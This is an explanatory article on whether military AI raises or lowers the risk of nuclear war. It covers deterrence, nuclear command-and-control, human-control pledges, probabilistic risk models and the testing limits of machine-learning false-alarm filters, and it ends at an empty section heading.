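# Whether advanced AI lowers or raises the risk of nuclear war

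## How nuclear war could start, and where AI enters nuclear forces

Nuclear war is armed conflict in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. The only such use was in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026 and had deployed roughly 4,012 of them with missiles and aircraft.

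All nine nuclear-armed states are also investing in military artificial intelligence (AI). Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines AI as the use of machines for tasks that people once believed required human intelligence. AI could make nuclear war less likely by helping officers recognise a false alarm or helping inspectors verify a treaty. It could also make war more likely by exposing hidden weapons, rushing leaders' decisions or leading people to trust it too much. Horowitz considers the integration of AI into nuclear forces too recent for anyone to settle the question empirically, so much of the debate is about how deterrence works and which parts of nuclear systems AI could change.

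### Deterrence and the time available

A state that relies on deterrence by retaliation threatens to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. The threat is credible only if enough of its weapons would survive the attack. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability, and states protect it by putting missiles in submarines, on mobile launchers or in hardened silos.

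A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and command systems, not its cities. Its success depends heavily on whether it destroys the last few per cent of the weapons. If a state owns 300 warheads, an attack that destroys 95 per cent of them leaves 15, enough to devastate several cities. An attack that destroys 99 per cent leaves 3, which an attacker with missile defences might hope to stop. People who study deterrence therefore worry about better tracking of submarines and mobile launchers, which AI might provide.

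Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. When every such state trusts its second-strike capability, none has to hurry. War is still possible, as Horowitz points out, but between stable rivals it would have to be deliberate. Horowitz also uses the concept to predict that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces, and that a state that fears losing those forces has more reason to trade human judgement for speed.

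One way to gain speed is to launch on warning, which means launching in response to sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has landed. Flight times limit how long a leader then has to decide. An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast may take 10 to 15. Some of that time goes to detecting and confirming the launch, then sending the order and firing the missiles. This leaves a leader perhaps ten minutes to decide if the attack comes from an intercontinental missile, and very little if it comes from a nearby submarine. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes of "mere minutes" under launch on warning, though leaders may have days or weeks in other scenarios.

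Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have even less time to respond. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) note that short transit times add to the pressure to answer a perceived attack at once. Other SIPRI researchers suggest that fear of falling behind in AI could itself push a state towards launch on warning. The time limit currently matters most for Russia and the United States, which own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda believe are on high alert.

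### Three pathways

Nuclear war could start with a false alarm, if a satellite system mistakes reflected sunlight for missile launches, officers pass the warning up, and a president retaliates for an attack that never happened. It could grow out of an escalating crisis, such as a border war in which the losing side uses a small nuclear weapon to stop the other's advance. Or it could start with a deliberate first strike by a government that believes it can destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack.

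These pathways depend on different factors. Better sensors help against false alarms but don't stop a leader who reads the situation correctly and chooses to escalate. A state's declared policy matters more in a crisis. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, whereas Russia and the United States reserve the option. Escalation may also be what Chernavskikh and Palayer call inadvertent, when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, for example through a conventional strike that happens to damage the rival's nuclear forces.

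The pathways can also combine. Officers are more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, and a government that expects an imminent attack may strike first out of fear, even if it expects to gain nothing. A change that reduces the risk from one pathway can therefore increase the risk from another. For example, sensors that track mobile missiles more reliably might reassure the country that operates the sensors but alarm the country whose missiles they track.

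### The chain from sensor to order

A state uses its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system to detect attacks and to order or withhold nuclear use. The system consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications links that connect a radar station to a head of government and a head of government to a missile crew. It can be pictured as a chain of four stages.

At the sensor link, satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars track the object in flight. At the assessment link, officers judge whether the signals amount to an attack, how large it is and where it is heading. At the decision link, the leader consults advisers and chooses among prepared options. At the order link, an authenticated message goes to the launch crews. According to Shanahan, US doctrine also counts planning nuclear operations and maintaining the forces as functions of command, and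 both go on long before any crisis. The real system is far more complicated than a chain. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them.

Computers have been part of this chain since the 1960s. In the United States, a human had to activate the Emergency Action Message, the order to launch, and machines then sent it to commanders in the field. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system intended to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. According to most accounts Horowitz reviews, Perimeter would contact the General Staff if it detected signs of a nuclear attack. If no answer came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

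All of this was rule-based automation, in which engineers write down what the machine does in each circumstance. A machine-learning system instead derives its behaviour from patterns in training data. It can therefore handle signals too varied to write rules for, but its errors are harder to foresee. Developers of a nuclear warning algorithm would also have to train it largely on simulations, because no state has a stock of recorded nuclear attacks.

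Machine learning is entering nuclear forces first at the sensor and assessment links. US early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically and leave the interpretation to human operators, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks (detections that look like missiles but are not). *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. According to Agahi, the project would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Both are development efforts, and neither shows that a learned model now determines what counts as an attack.

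### How far integration has gone by 2026

Any survey of AI in nuclear forces is partly guesswork because the programmes are secret. Kristensen and Korda say machine learning clearly now contributes to the development and operation of many nuclear command, control and communications systems. They assume its main role is in support functions such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. Nobody outside the programmes can check that assumption.

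Plans to use AI for maintenance are at least public. TechRadar reported in *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* (2026) that the service wants a single AI interface to records on its Minuteman III missiles, which it now keeps in some 60 disconnected systems. A mistake there might take a missile out of service or leave a fault unrepaired, but it would not give a president a false warning of attack.

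Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear AI at the Pentagon is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Scharre and Depp also note that the US military used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent war with Iran, and those activities inform nuclear decisions. AI could therefore contribute to the information that reaches a president during a nuclear crisis, even if the Pentagon gives nuclear uses low priority.

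Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made this his main concern. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, but he thought AI was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems. His view that no such intent was evident is hard to reconcile with Kristensen and Korda's judgement. The difference is probably due in part to definitions, since a maintenance tool may or may not count as AI "in" NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), described AI as already moving into intelligence, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. It didn't list the systems involved, so its account is better evidence that AI is spreading into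 these areas than of how far it has spread.

The evidence on China is thinner and mostly second-hand. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a US-sponsored study that places nuclear authority with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body. In a nuclear campaign, its orders would probably go straight to the launch units. China is thought to be adding over-the-horizon radars and early-warning satellites, and Saalman's survey of technical, media and industry reports lists radars and early-warning platforms among the places where AI supports decisions and situational awareness. Kristensen and Korda estimate that most Chinese warheads remain in storage away from their missiles. This leaves more time to question a warning than a force on alert would have, although China may have begun to deploy a small number of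 warheads.

The best-known Russian case is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Analysts dispute how close it is to deployment, and Horowitz mentions doubts that it exists at all. If Russia fields it, it could spend long periods at sea with no crew on board to notice that something had gone wrong.

### What a promise of human control covers

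On 16 November 2024, in Lima, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) compares its wording with an earlier commitment by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some form of this commitment. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the texts, several of which come from reports to the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

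| State | Commitment | Links the wording reaches |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NPT report, May 2026: a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Assessment, decision, order |
| United Kingdom, France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022: human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Assessment, decision, order |
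| China | With the United States, November 2024: "the decision to use nuclear weapons"; white paper, November 2025: "all relevant weapons systems" | Decision; the later text names no link |
| Russia | NPT report, 2026: human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | Names no link |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026: "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution: supports human control over "employment decisions"; also endorsed a 2024 summit text with the wider "informing and executing" wording | Decision; assessment and order through the summit text |

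The narrower promises don't restrict the use of AI before the decision. For example, a machine-learning model could classify a set of radar tracks as 200 incoming missiles, a second program could estimate where they will land, and a third could rank the possible responses. If the president then read the summary and gave the order, a human would have controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi agreed, even though software had shaped nearly everything the president knew about the apparent attack. The British government allowed for something like this in its 2022 defence AI strategy, where it promised human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

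The wider wording helps less than it seems to, because a human can help "inform" a decision by taking part in the assessment step and still accept whatever the software produces. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own contrary evidence automation bias, and it is easy to fall into with a ten-minute deadline. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" describes weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise each target, so it is of little use for intelligence summaries. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what states mean by human control. Russia has opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states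 on how to put the principle into practice.

Even so, states have reasons for restraint that do not depend on promises. Militaries want systems that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Horowitz therefore doubts that many states would completely automate warning, let alone launch. This argument is persuasive for launch authority, where a machine would take power from the people who decide whether to install it. It is weaker for sensors and assessment, where AI appears to give those people more information and time.

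Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that when most people picture the human in the loop, they think of someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American attack to be false. Petrov was a watch officer who assessed warnings and had no authority to use nuclear weapons. A government that promised only to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons could replace his post with software without breaking that promise.

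## Defining the net effect and the baseline to compare it with

Software in Petrov's post might make fewer mistakes than an officer, but nuclear war could still become more likely if commanders trusted those mistakes more than they would an officer's. Anyone judging whether AI is stabilising therefore has to consider how each mistake would affect the decision to launch.

One way to do this is to divide the risk into pathways, and each pathway into steps. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, separated wars that a state starts knowing it is not under nuclear attack from wars that it starts because it wrongly believes it is. For each kind they multiplied the yearly rate of triggering events by the chance that such an event leads to a nuclear strike, and then added the results. If that chance is split into two steps, the yearly risk R is:

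R = the sum, over all pathways, of t × m × u

Here t is the number of triggers a year, m is the chance that people misread a trigger or that it escalates, and u is the chance that the misreading or escalation ends in nuclear use.

| Pathway | Trigger (t) | Misreading or escalation (m) | Nuclear use (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A sensor or computer wrongly indicates an attack | Officers pass the warning to the leader as credible | The leader launches |
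| Escalating crisis | Two nuclear-armed states confront each other | The confrontation grows until one side fears defeat or the loss of its forces | One side uses a nuclear weapon |
| Deliberate first strike | A government considers destroying a rival's weapons | It concludes that the attack would succeed | It orders the attack |

R is the average number of nuclear wars per year. The net effect of AI is R with AI in use minus R in the same world without it, so a negative number means that AI makes nuclear war less likely. If R stays constant, the probability of at least one war in T years is 1 − e^(−R×T). When R is low, it almost equals the probability of war in a single year. An R of 0.01 gives a probability of 1 per cent in a year, 9.5 per cent in a decade and 63 per cent in a century.

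AI can push the three factors in different directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has two serious false alarms a year, that officers pass on 1 in 100 as credible, and that the leader launches in 1 in 100 of those cases. The risk is 0.0002 a year. If AI halves the number of false alarms but officers now pass on 3 in 100, the risk rises to 0.0003. Baum and colleagues note that crises raise both the number of triggers and the chance that each one leads to war. AI that made crises more common would therefore add to the danger from false alarms even if it had no effect on the sensors.

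The cryptographer Martin Hellman used this method in 2008 to estimate the risk that something like the Cuban missile crisis would end in full-scale war between the United States and Russia. According to Baum and colleagues, he took two numbers from history, 0.06 initiating events a year and a one-in-three chance that such an event becomes a crisis of that kind. Nobody has ever observed the later steps, so he assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use, and the same range for escalation from there to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, and the 25-fold spread comes entirely from the two assumed ranges.

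### Counting false alarms

The false-alarm pathway has the best public records, largely because two US senators investigated the warning system after a computer fault caused alerts in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described three levels of conference in which American command posts evaluated a possible attack.

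In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared their data. The warning system had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so it picked up other things in the atmosphere and on the ground that can resemble a rocket motor in infrared satellite data. Officers also held these conferences when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor. The conference ended when the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace defence command, judged whether the data showed a threat. If a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to help the forces survive an attack. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in the president.

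| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) rounds these figures to between 1,500 and 2,000 display conferences a year, with fewer than 100 potentially threatening. That fits 1979, but the rate in the first half of 1980 would have produced more than 4,000 routine conferences and about 140 possible threats over the full year. The routine count is a poor guide to the danger because it rises whenever operators adjust their sensors.

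The threat assessment conferences are more informative. There were four in eighteen months, one for every 37 possible threats. The causes were a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit, simulated attack data that had got into NORAD's computers, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. The simulated data and the faulty chip were problems inside the American computer system, so better recognition of sensor signals would not have helped in those two cases.

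In the formula, t was between two and three a year. Officers took none of the four warnings to a missile attack conference, but zero out of four is statistically compatible with a true chance as high as one in two. There were no data for u, because no US president had ever faced the decision.

### The 2013 model of inadvertent war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to fill these gaps for the United States and Russia. They defined inadvertent war as a launch in response to an attack that isn't happening. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. They multiplied the rate of threat assessment conferences by the chance that one becomes a missile attack conference and by the chance that the leader then launches. Their main inputs were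 the yearly numbers of these conferences in the United States from 1977 to 1983. They also included nuclear terrorism that looks like a state's attack, which added little to the total.

Barrett and colleagues calculated the risk separately for periods of calm and crisis. They assumed that in a crisis, even an alarm that led only to a display conference could reach the leader as a credible warning if officers did not resolve it in time. The chance that they would not is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time officers need. Assuming launch on warning, the most likely values in the appendix are 3.5 minutes for officers to resolve an alarm (y) and, for a US president to decide (w), about 20 minutes if the apparent attack comes from land-based missiles or 3.25 minutes if it comes from a submarine. With these values, officers would fail to resolve about 0.3 per cent of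 the land-based alarms in time, but about 40 per cent of the submarine alarms.

Since most inputs were uncertain, the researchers gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times. The annual chance of inadvertent war averaged 2 per cent, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The average falls to 1 per cent if leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, so crises account for about half the risk, although the inputs imply only about 14 hours of crisis in an average year (a 2.7 per cent chance of a three-week crisis). On these assumptions, how AI performs in a crisis matters about as much as how it performs the rest of the time.

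The weakest part of the model is the leader's decision. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false warning that led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, Russian radar's detection of a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. They treated this as a single trial with no launch, and their statistical method gave an average launch probability of one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so they drew that probability evenly from 0 to 1, which averages one in two. Neither number reflects evidence about how presidents behave. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the estimated risk would fall by a factor of more than thirty.

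Other inputs are also uncertain. The false-alarm counts are more than forty years old because NORAD has not released any since the mid-1980s. The researchers assumed that the Russian warning system works much like the American one, based the chance of a crisis mostly on the Cold War, and treated false alarms as independent random events. They advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific results.

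The trend in false alarms matters for AI. When the researchers reduced the number of false alarms in the model, the risk fell less than proportionally. They had inferred the chance that officers take an alarm to the president from the number of past alarms that officers had dismissed, so fewer alarms meant less evidence that officers dismiss them. This effect comes from the statistical method and is not direct evidence of how officers behave. But something similar could happen in practice if people who rarely see a false alarm become worse at recognising one.

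Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* estimates the probability at around 0.38 per cent a year, less than half the 2013 median, even though it covers causes besides false alarms. Baum and colleagues declined to estimate a total because it would have required too much guesswork. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, extended the fault trees to include the escalation of a conventional war and Russia's automated retaliation system, and observed that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent war.

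An uncertain baseline doesn't always prevent a judgement about AI's net effect. If AI changed only the false-alarm pathway and halved the risk there, it would lower the total risk whatever the starting figure. The baseline for each pathway matters when AI lowers the risk from one and raises it from another. Suppose AI halves the risk from false alarms and raises the risk from crises by a fifth. The total would rise if false alarms initially contributed 0.1 per cent a year and crises 0.5 per cent, but fall if those figures were reversed.

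### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which might seem to prove that the yearly risk is tiny. It doesn't. If the probability of war is p every year, the probability of 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest p that the record does not reject at the usual level of statistical confidence:

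p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 per cent a year

| Yearly probability of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |

The record counts against a risk of 5 per cent a year, but it barely distinguishes 1 per cent from 0.01 per cent. Someone who first thought those two equally likely should now favour the lower one by only a little more than two to one. Barrett and colleagues ran the same test on the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and got a ceiling of 8 per cent a year. Their average estimate of 2 per cent was well below that ceiling, but almost any other estimate would also have fallen below it.

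The calculation also assumes that every year is equally dangerous, but 1962 was plainly more dangerous than most. A large enough nuclear war might also have left few people to study the record, so the absence of such a war from the record is weaker evidence of low risk than it appears.

The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from the years ahead. If AI halved a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of twenty years without nuclear war would rise from 82 to 90 per cent, so that outcome would be likely with or without the reduction.

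Hellman compares the years of nuclear deterrence to coin tosses that have all come up tails. He argues that we can learn more about the risk by also analyzing partial failures, such as crises and false alarms. Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents for this kind of analysis, but did not score how close each came to war because experts disagree about this.

### Choices that can reverse the answer

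People who agree on every risk estimate can still disagree about whether AI helps if they compare it with different baselines. In the 2013 model, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. It falls to 0.5 per cent if both secretly take their forces off alert half the time. An AI warning system that cut the risk to 0.6 per cent would improve on today's systems but reduce the risk less than either of these measures, neither of which needs AI.

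The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A government choosing how to spend its money and diplomatic effort should compare AI with the best alternative. For a forecast, today's systems with ordinary maintenance are a better baseline, because governments have been slow to adopt measures they can't verify. That baseline already includes some AI, since militaries widely use machine learning in support roles.

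The baseline level of performance also varies. According to a 2011 US military instruction on missile warning, examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), operators can adjust the balance between detecting launches and issuing false reports, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders accept more false reports in order to get faster warnings. For an attack on North America, they want near certainty and look for confirmation from both satellites and radar. If AI improved the sensors, a state could use the improvement to reduce false alarms, which would directly reduce t, or to get earlier warnings with the same number of false alarms, which would not directly reduce it.

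The net effect also depends on who uses the AI. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, found five areas in which AI could raise or lower nuclear risk depending on who used it, how and for what purpose. They include missile defence, planning and the performance of non-nuclear forces. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how states whose weapons become easier to find and destroy would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. The net effect therefore has to include false alarms in the country being tracked, even if that country uses no AI.

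Most of the literature deals with AI of limited ability. Horowitz considers systems built for specific tasks, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) sets aside superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) as a different class of risk. An estimate of how software that filters radar signals affects the risk of nuclear war can't simply be scaled up to AI that might locate every submarine.

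The net effect may also change over time. Horowitz expects military uses of AI to go through an early period of hype, when people believe a system works better than it does and stop looking for its errors. Later there may be a "trust gap", when the system is better than people believe. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk for five years and then subtracts 0.1 points for twenty. It raises the total risk over the first five years and lowers it over the full 25, although the later reduction cannot undo a war that happens early on. McDonnell and colleagues looked ahead to about 2035, which might fall in either period.

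A count of nuclear wars does not distinguish the use of one small weapon from an exchange of thousands. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) considers escalation from conventional to nuclear war separately from escalation from limited to all-out nuclear war, and AI could affect the two differently. If AI halved the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use but tripled the chance that nuclear use becomes all-out war, there would be half as many nuclear wars but 50 per cent more all-out ones. Severity also affects how much weight false alarms deserve. A leader who launches because of a false alarm believes that a nuclear attack is already under way, so there may be no limited stage at which to stop, as Baum and colleagues point out.

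## Whether machine learning can tell false alarms from real launches

False alarms begin with sensors, so AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war most directly by helping to interpret sensor data. Software that reliably distinguished missiles from things that resemble them would give officers fewer warnings to assess and more time for each. The US Space Force has tested such software with impressive results, but on a much easier problem than recognising a nuclear attack.

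### What the sensors detect

An infrared satellite can detect the heat of a burning rocket motor from about 22,000 miles (36,000 kilometres) away, the height at which the newest US warning satellites will operate (ASDNews, *1st Next-Gen GEO-Based Missile Warning Satellite*, 2025). But the sensors on the older Defense Support Program warning satellites also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). The United States launched the first of those satellites in 1970 and retired the last two in September 2026.

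Computers remove much of this background by comparing successive images and looking for a bright spot that changes the way a rocket would. The Russian Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies estimated that a scanning satellite sensor would take 3 to 4 seconds to sweep its field of view. The sensor's designers would choose the exact time based on how much detail they needed and how fast the background changed.

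The satellites lose the missile when its motor burns out, a few minutes after launch. Ground radars pick it up when it rises above their horizon. This method dates from the 1950s, according to the Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*. Because a radar times the echo of its own signal, it can follow a cold object and calculate where it will land. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* also includes satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions in US attack warning, but these can confirm an attack only after a weapon has gone off.

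Infrared satellites and radars make different mistakes. A forest fire can look like a launch to an infrared satellite, but it gives no radar echo from space. Debris falling out of orbit can show up on radar, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. The US military therefore requires two different sources to confirm an incoming missile before it retaliates. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes this rule, known as dual phenomenology. US Strategic Command also relies on stereo infrared coverage, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*. Two satellites that view the same spot from different angles can fix its position, and a reflection that dazzles one of them may not reach the other.

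Suppose that satellites and radars each wrongly indicate an attack in one hour out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour only once in a million hours, or 114 years, on average. The benefit of having two sensors disappears if both feed a faulty computer. It may also disappear in wartime, because an enemy can destroy one of them. Key US radars were hit in the 2026 war with Iran (Novelly 2026, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’*).

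### The False Track Reduction project

The Space Force's False Track Reduction project is the best-documented attempt to use machine learning to tell false alarms from real launches. In *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Sodders (2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, about 1,200 of them false for every real one. A team at Space Systems Command, which buys the service's equipment, proposed a filter and won $3 million of its $5.4 million budget in an internal competition. In *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, Kane compared the idea to a spam filter.

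The filter is a classifier trained on past tracks that people have labelled real or false. It learns which combinations of features go with each label, then scores every new track. According to Sodders, the algorithms use dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which developed the software, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET that it also uses shape. Motion is useful because a ballistic missile climbs and accelerates along a characteristic curve, while a fire stays in place. Agahi describes another possible method, which is to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

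In a proof of concept on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, Northrop's filter cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real events. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, says the figure applies to the geostationary satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the successor to the Defense Support Program.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
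|---|---|---|
| False tracks per real event | 1,200 | 240 |
| Share of tracks that are real | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| Tracks a month | 6,500 | about 1,300 |
| Tracks a day | about 215 | about 43 |

The filter would save operators a lot of work. But 99.6 per cent of the tracks it left would still be false alarms, so a track that passed the filter wouldn't be good evidence of a launch.

### How much a test without misses can prove

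A warning filter can pass a false alarm or discard a real missile, and the second error is worse for the people who rely on it. A test in which the filter discards no real missiles is reassuring only if the test included many of them. If the filter misses none of n real missile tracks, its highest plausible miss rate is about 3/n, by the same calculation used for the 81 years without nuclear war.

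The Space Force has published the total number of tracks in the test but not the number of real ones, and the answer depends almost entirely on the second number.

| Real tracks among the 100,000 | Highest miss rate consistent with no misses |
|---|---|
| 83 (the same mix as in daily use) | 3.6% |
| 650 (about ten years of real events) | 0.5% |
| 50,000 (half the test) | 0.006% |

The last row is hard to believe. At 6,500 events a month and 1,200 false ones for each real one, the satellites record five or six real events a month, so collecting 50,000 real ones would take more than 700 years. The true rate may be higher, since SBIRS detected hundreds of missiles in 2024, according to a Lockheed Martin release carried on I-Connect007. Wars may have raised that number, or one "event" may include a whole salvo. Unless the developers added simulated launches, the test probably showed only that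 the miss rate is below a few per cent, which is a much weaker result than "no misses" suggests.

Astronomers have published fuller results for a similar filter. *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey* (Chyba Rabeendran and Denneau, 2021) describes a neural network trained to separate asteroids from false tracks caused by stars, electronics and optics. The network first sorts each small image into one of eight classes, such as a streak or a cosmic ray, then combines the results for four images into a probability that the track is real. It reduced the number of possible near-Earth objects that astronomers had to screen by 90 per cent but missed 0.4 per cent of real asteroids, even though its designers had prioritised keeping real ones.

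A missile filter with a miss rate of 0.4 per cent would have a 72 per cent chance of passing a test on 83 real tracks without an error. Showing that the rate was below 0.4 per cent would take about 750 real tracks. Chyba Rabeendran and Denneau also left some sources of false tracks out of the training data, including internal reflections and the effects of clouds, because they were rare and varied too much in appearance. In nuclear warning, rare and odd-looking signals matter most. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused the false alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983.

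What the filter does with a track it classifies as false also matters. Chyba Rabeendran and Denneau point out that an asteroid removed before human screening is in effect unobserved, and other surveys may not find it. Sodders describes the missile filter as reducing the number of false events that operators see. Stengel instead described software that would flag a doubtful track and still show it to the operator for a decision. Showing operators every track lets them catch the filter's mistakes but saves less work. If the filter removes tracks before operators see them, nobody can notice a missile it has wrongly removed, except through another sensor.

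### What entered service, and what the Pentagon wants next

The Space Force planned to accept False Track Reduction for operational use by March 2025, but it does not appear to have announced that it did so. On 23 September 2025 it accepted a different system, new data-processing software for the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado, under the FORGE programme. Space Systems Command said the software would improve sensor processing and detect threats faster. Space Operations Command, whose squadron uses the software, expected it to work faster and more accurately. Neither command mentioned False Track Reduction in its announcement.

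SciTec (2025), the developer, said that the software contains "AI/ML throughout the stack" and dramatically increases the system's sensitivity, so that it can detect more and stealthier threats sooner. This is advertising, but it is also the clearest public statement that machine learning has entered operational US missile warning. SciTec gave no figure for false tracks, and Stengel told C4ISRNET that these increase as sensors become more sensitive. AI at one stage may therefore create some of the false tracks that a filter at the next stage has to remove.

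In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would merge radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. Under the request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the software would have to display new data within five seconds, and preferably two, with a confidence score, an explanation of its reasoning and a record of the data's sources. It would also send results directly to automated command systems. Peck reports that the alerts are to support workflows with an analyst "in the loop", a human "on the loop" or full automation. The request covers missile defence and space threats in general and does not mention decisions about nuclear retaliation.

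The Defense Innovation Unit requires proposals to include transparent reasoning and documentation for government evaluators. It treats a demonstrated ability to validate the software against representative test cases and a record of improving accuracy over existing systems as optional advantages. Bidders therefore don't need to show that their software makes fewer mistakes than existing systems, though the Pentagon may test the winning software thoroughly later.

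Merging the data could also weaken the protection that separate sensors provide. If the satellites report 20 missiles and the radars report none, an officer who sees both reports has a reason to wait, but one who sees only a single alert with a confidence score of 70 per cent may not know that the sensors disagree. The required record of data sources would help if the officer had time to open it.

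### How far a warning should change a leader's mind

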